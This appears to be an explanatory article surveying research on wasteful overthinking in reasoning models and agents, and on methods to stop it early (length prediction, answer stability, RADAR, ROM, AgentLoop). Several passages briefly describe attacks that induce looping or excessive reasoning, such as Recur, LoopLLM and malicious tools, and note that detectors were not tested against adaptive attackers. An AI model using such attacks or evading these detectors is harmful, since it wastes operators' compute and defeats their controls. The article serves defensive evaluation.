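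*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) calls extra reasoning verbose if the final answer is still correct, and harmful if the model had the right answer but ends with a wrong one. On problems from a 2025 American mathematics competition, Alibaba's Qwen3 averaged 372.5 steps and got 58.3% right. Stopping at its first correct answer each time would have cut the average to 29.9 steps and raised accuracy to 91.7%.

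No one could build such a stopping rule, because it requires knowing the correct answer. The test also gives a model many chances to be right by luck. Five independent guesses at a four-option question would include the right answer 76% of the time. Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the explanation, because harmful overthinking was more common on questions without listed options (24% of solved questions, compared with 11%), where guessing is harder. The 91.7% is still best read as an upper bound.

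Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, reduced the effect of luck by having the model answer 16 times at each point where they cut off its reasoning. They tested six open models on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy peaked, and final accuracy was 9.03 percentage points below the peak. Some of this drop may be noise, since the highest of many imprecise measurements tends to be too high.

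Accuracy can fall more on questions where less of the reasoning is wasted. On one set of mathematics problems, 78.8% of the reasoning came after the best stopping point, but accuracy fell by only 1.8 points. On graduate-level science questions, 61.4% came after that point, and accuracy fell by 17.0 points.

Guan and colleagues also calculated how well an ideal controller could do if it knew the result of every cut. The second column of the table gives the share of the normal reasoning tokens this controller would need to match full reasoning's accuracy of about 72%.

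| What the ideal controller chooses | Tokens needed to match full reasoning | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | 73% |
| A token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
| A stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | 81% |

The last row is much better than the second because the same model can need very different amounts of reasoning in two attempts at the same question. Monitoring each attempt therefore has a larger potential gain than setting a limit in advance. The three published methods tested, one of each kind, all fell short of the ideal.

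### Predicting the length in advance

Stopping useless reasoning before it starts would save the most computation. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, found that a model's internal activations just after it reads a question are a good predictor of how long it will reason. In one experiment on mathematics problems, a linear formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.84 with the actual lengths.

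Predicted lengths rose considerably when the researchers applied an overthinking attack to everyday questions. They suggested a possible use for this, in which an operator sends requests with long predicted lengths to a cheaper model. But hard problems also lead to long predictions, and the researchers gave no false-alarm rate. Attackers can also use length prediction, as the training of ReasoningBomb showed.

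Pu, Saxon and colleagues (2025), in *ThoughtTerminator*, used software that estimates a question's difficulty and sets a token limit based on it. The software regularly gives the model the number of tokens remaining, and forces it to answer if it reaches the limit without having done so.

For the reasoning model QwQ-32B, this method reduced a measure of wasted tokens by 91%, but accuracy fell from 94% to 80%. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 50% to 80%. All five models ended up with accuracy between 79% and 81%, so the method improved the weaker models but made the stronger ones less accurate.

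### Stopping when the answer stays the same

Another approach is to ask the model for an answer after each step and stop when the answer no longer changes. Caldarella and colleagues tried this on models that reason about images.

| Stopping rule | Average steps | Accuracy | Harmful overthinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model stops by itself | 17.2 | 66.5% | 10.1% |
| Five unchanged answers | 8.9 | 64.3% | 18.4% |
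| Two unchanged answers | 5.1 | 63.2% | 14.1% |

Stopping after two unchanged answers cut the number of steps by 70% but lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. The rule can stop a model while it is temporarily wrong. If the correct answer were 12 and the model's successive answers were 12, 9, 9, 9 and 12, the rule would stop it at the third 9, one step before it returned to 12.

The rise in harmful overthinking is less certain than the loss of accuracy. Adding accuracy to the harmful-overthinking rate gives the share of questions for which the model had the right answer at some point. This share is 76.6% for the full traces and 82.7% when reasoning stops after five unchanged answers, but shortening the same traces can't increase it. The researchers may have generated new traces or counted differently.

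The same idea did better on text questions. *ROM* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Dynasor, a published method that stops a model once its answer is stable. On three models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, it shortened the output by 11%, 39% and 14%, and average accuracy rose by 1.2 to 4.6 points. But it often acted too late to save much. On one set of mathematics problems, it stopped the smallest model in 83.3% of runs, but in only 25.7% before the model had nearly finished.

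### RADAR: excessive reflection and literal repetition

A model can waste tokens by writing the same sentence over and over or by expressing the same doubt in new words. Software can easily find a repeated sentence, but a reworded doubt looks much like careful checking. In one published example, a model correctly calculated the weight of some sweets, then kept writing that the question might contain a misprint, without settling into a repeated phrase.

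In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) developed a detector called RADAR to separate these cases. They sorted traces into four states.

| State | What the model does | Main test for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | Works straight towards an answer | No rechecking |
| Effective reflection | Checks or corrects its work, then answers | One to five rechecks that make progress |
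| Excessive reflection | Keeps reconsidering a complete answer | More than five rechecks, with little new information |
| Persistent looping | Repeats the same words | Reaches the output limit with unusually frequent phrases |

RADAR recognises these states from the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, rather than from the text. It uses two measures. The first is how the model divides its attention between the prompt and its own output. The second compares how much attention it gives to the same words in both places, with 1 meaning an identical pattern. On one model, the second measure averaged 0.81 for direct answering and 0.71 for effective reflection, but 0.12 for excessive reflection and 0.39 for looping. A simple classifier combines both measures with the length so far to estimate the probability of each state.

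Across five open models, RADAR identified the state correctly in an average of 89.8% of traces. At a 50% confidence threshold, it flagged three kinds of successful attack after an average of 75, 997 and 450 tokens. Literal repetition began later, after 994, 2,141 and 4,447 tokens respectively. A 90% threshold would have delayed detection of the first two kinds until after repetition had begun.

RADAR was less reliable on some useful reasoning, identifying the right state only 48 to 68% of the time on econometrics questions. In many of these errors, it probably confused direct answering with effective reflection, which would do no harm because neither state triggers a correction.

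RADAR's response to failed attacks is more worrying. The researchers relabelled these traces as harmless because the model had not looped. One of the attacks, Recur, prompts a model to keep reconsidering. On three models, RADAR recognised at most 18% of failed Recur traces as harmless. On a fourth, it classed all of them as excessive reflection, yet the results table lists these classifications as correct. That model's overall accuracy of 93.8%, the highest of the five models, is therefore probably too high. Some alarms may have been justified, since a model can waste tokens without looping. However, RADAR's training data included Recur traces, so it may partly have learned to recognise that attack.

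When RADAR detects a problem, it shifts the model's attention towards the normal pattern instead of stopping the reply. This reduced the average loop rate under attack from 37.0% to 27.2%, though the results varied by type of attack.

| Attack | Loop rate without RADAR | With RADAR |
|---|---|---|
| Recur | 16.0% | 12.0% |
| LoopLLM, which causes literal repetition | 34.4% | 12.8% |
| Questions with a necessary fact missing | 60.8% | 52.8% |

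RADAR had little effect on loops caused by missing facts. These loops matter even without an attacker, because people often forget to mention a relevant fact. With RADAR, average accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 67.5% to 71.5%, although one model lost 0.8 points.

The researchers compared RADAR with two other defences on that model, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Defence | Loop rate under attack | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
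|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 66.4% |
| RADAR | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| AUSteer, which adjusts other internal values | 37.3% | 66.4% |
| No three-token sequence may occur twice | 0% | 58.4% |

Banning repeated sequences ended every loop but lowered accuracy by 8 points, probably because useful reasoning often repeats names, numbers and parts of equations. The ban also doesn't stop a model from rewording the same doubt. AUSteer did slightly better than RADAR on both measures, so RADAR's main advantage is that it identifies the kind of problem. Only someone who runs the model can use RADAR, because commercial APIs don't normally give customers attention data.

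### ROM: recognising the end of the first correct solution

ROM also reads a model's internal signals, but uses them to detect when the model has finished its first correct solution. Wang and colleagues marked this point in recorded traces and trained a small additional network to recognise it. When the network's score passes a threshold, the software goes back to the end of a sentence or line and prompts the model for its final answer.

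Across five models and five sets of questions, ROM shortened the output by 28 to 77%, and accuracy stayed the same or improved in 22 of the 25 combinations. On two models, cutting the same share of the reasoning at random places lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 points. ROM's results therefore came from choosing where to stop, not just from stopping sooner.

These results qualify the finding that early stopping doesn't prevent harmful overthinking. An answer that stops changing can still be wrong, but ROM was trained on checked solutions. ROM still makes mistakes, especially when a model is about to correct itself. Nearly all the original training traces were right on the first attempt, so the first version of ROM tended to treat a second attempt as waste. It stopped too early in 10 of 15 traces where the model later corrected an error.

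After the researchers added examples of a wrong attempt followed by a correct one, this fell to 2 of 15. In 10.8% of 130 other traces, the improved version stopped before the first correct solution was complete. These early stops don't always produce a wrong answer, because the model may already have done most of the necessary work.

### Repeated calls, unchanged results and missing progress

An agent's tool calls and their results are easier to check than its reasoning. Software can compare each call with earlier ones, see whether the results have changed, and look for progress towards the goal. The first two checks take little compute, but they can wrongly flag an agent that is only waiting. For example, an agent exporting last year's sales may check the export's status repeatedly for several minutes and get the same result each time.

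| Step | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start the sales export | Started |
| 2 | Check the export | Running |
| 3 | Check the export | Running |
| 4 | Check the export | Running |
| 5 | Check the export | Finished |
| 6 | Download the file | Sales report |

A rule that stops an agent after three identical calls with identical results would end this task at step 4, just before the file was ready. Allowing ten calls would let it finish, but a slower export might need twenty. The three-call limit might have saved nearly 200 calls in the OverServe test, where the agent kept checking a directory update that never finished. The records of the two jobs look the same after three checks, and only the later results show that one was about to finish.

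A progress check needs more information. If the export tool reported how many records it had processed, the software could let the agent continue while the number rose, but this works only if the count is accurate. The operator can often avoid the problem by having ordinary software check the export and call the model again when the export finishes. The waiting then uses no tokens, and a timeout can end it if the export gets stuck.

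Comparing neighbouring calls also misses longer cycles, such as those Lee and colleagues induced with malicious tools. To detect one, the software has to compare the agent's current position with the whole session and decide whether returning to an earlier step was useful. For example, a programmer who runs the same test after every change is repeating a step usefully, because each result provides new information.

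### AgentLoop: checking what is still missing

*AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines a repetition check with a check for missing information. After a round of tool calls, an auxiliary model receives the user's request, the draft answer and a summary of the evidence. It reports whether the answer is complete, what is missing and whether another tool call is needed.

Separate software compares the latest calls and results with those of the previous round. Their similarity is

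0.55 × text similarity + 0.45 × (shared words / all distinct words)

For example, "sales report March" and "sales report April" share two of four distinct words, so the fraction in the second part is 0.5. The software then chooses one of three actions:

- If evidence is missing, the agent continues.
- If the evidence is there but the answer is incomplete, the agent writes the answer without calling more tools.
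- If the answer is complete and the calls and results have stopped changing, the agent stops.

AgentLoop gives missing evidence priority over repetition, so it would probably let the sales export finish. It would probably also let the OverServe agent run up to a round limit, because the requested update was still unfinished.

The researchers built AgentLoop to save computation, not to resist attacks. They tested it with two models on 1,855 requests from three collections and compared it with three other ways of running agents. It reduced total token cost by up to 88.44%. The abstract also reports up to 76.85% fewer tool calls, but the conclusion gives that figure as the reduction in rounds. These are maximums, so they don't show what a typical user would save.

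To find out what the completeness checks contributed, the researchers turned them off.

| Tasks | Average rounds | Rounds without checks | Accuracy | Accuracy without checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolBench | 3.4 | 7.4 | 93.8% | 61.2% |
| Open-Agent-Trace | 4.2 | 6.9 | 94.9% | 58.4% |

Without the checks, the agent did more work and gave worse answers. But the researchers also turned off the step that combines the evidence into an answer, which could account for much of the loss of accuracy. The test shows that the controls helped as a group, but not how much of the improvement came from detecting loops.

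The auxiliary model also made mistakes, with a precision of 0.840 and a recall of 0.913 on 96 hand-labelled requests chosen to include many difficult ones. If a positive result means that the answer was complete, about one in six of its "complete" judgments was wrong. The similarity check treats a paraphrase as a change, so an honest agent may run an extra round after the evidence has stopped improving.

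### Attacks on the detectors and false alarms

None of the main tests included an attacker who knew about the detector and adapted to it. Most of the methods were designed to reduce the computation needed for ordinary use, so their developers had little reason to test against such an attacker. The table shows what each group tested.

| Method | Attacks in the main tests | Reported errors on honest work |
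|---|---|---|
| Length prediction | One overthinking attack | No false-alarm rate |
| ThoughtTerminator | None | Accuracy fell by up to 14 points |
| Unchanged answers | None | Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 3.3 points on image questions |
| RADAR | Several existing attacks | No separate false-alarm rate |
| ROM | None | 10.8% of 130 traces stopped too early |
| AgentLoop | None | Precision 0.840 on difficult requests |

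RADAR has the best evidence of working against attacks, but those attacks were not designed to evade it. A detector will probably perform worse against an attacker who has studied it.

Even a small error rate matters when attacks are rare. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and ROM's early-stop rate applied to all the others, ROM would stop about 108 legitimate requests too early for every attack. Its decisions also can't serve as an attack alarm, because models often overthink even without an attack. On one set of mathematics problems, ROM shortened 82.7% of a model's ordinary replies because the model had overthought most of them.

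An operator could avoid many of these errors by turning on the detector only after a request has used several times the normal number of tokens. Most legitimate requests would then finish without interference, but the operator would give up the savings on ordinary overthinking, and every attack could use at least that many tokens before the detector acted.
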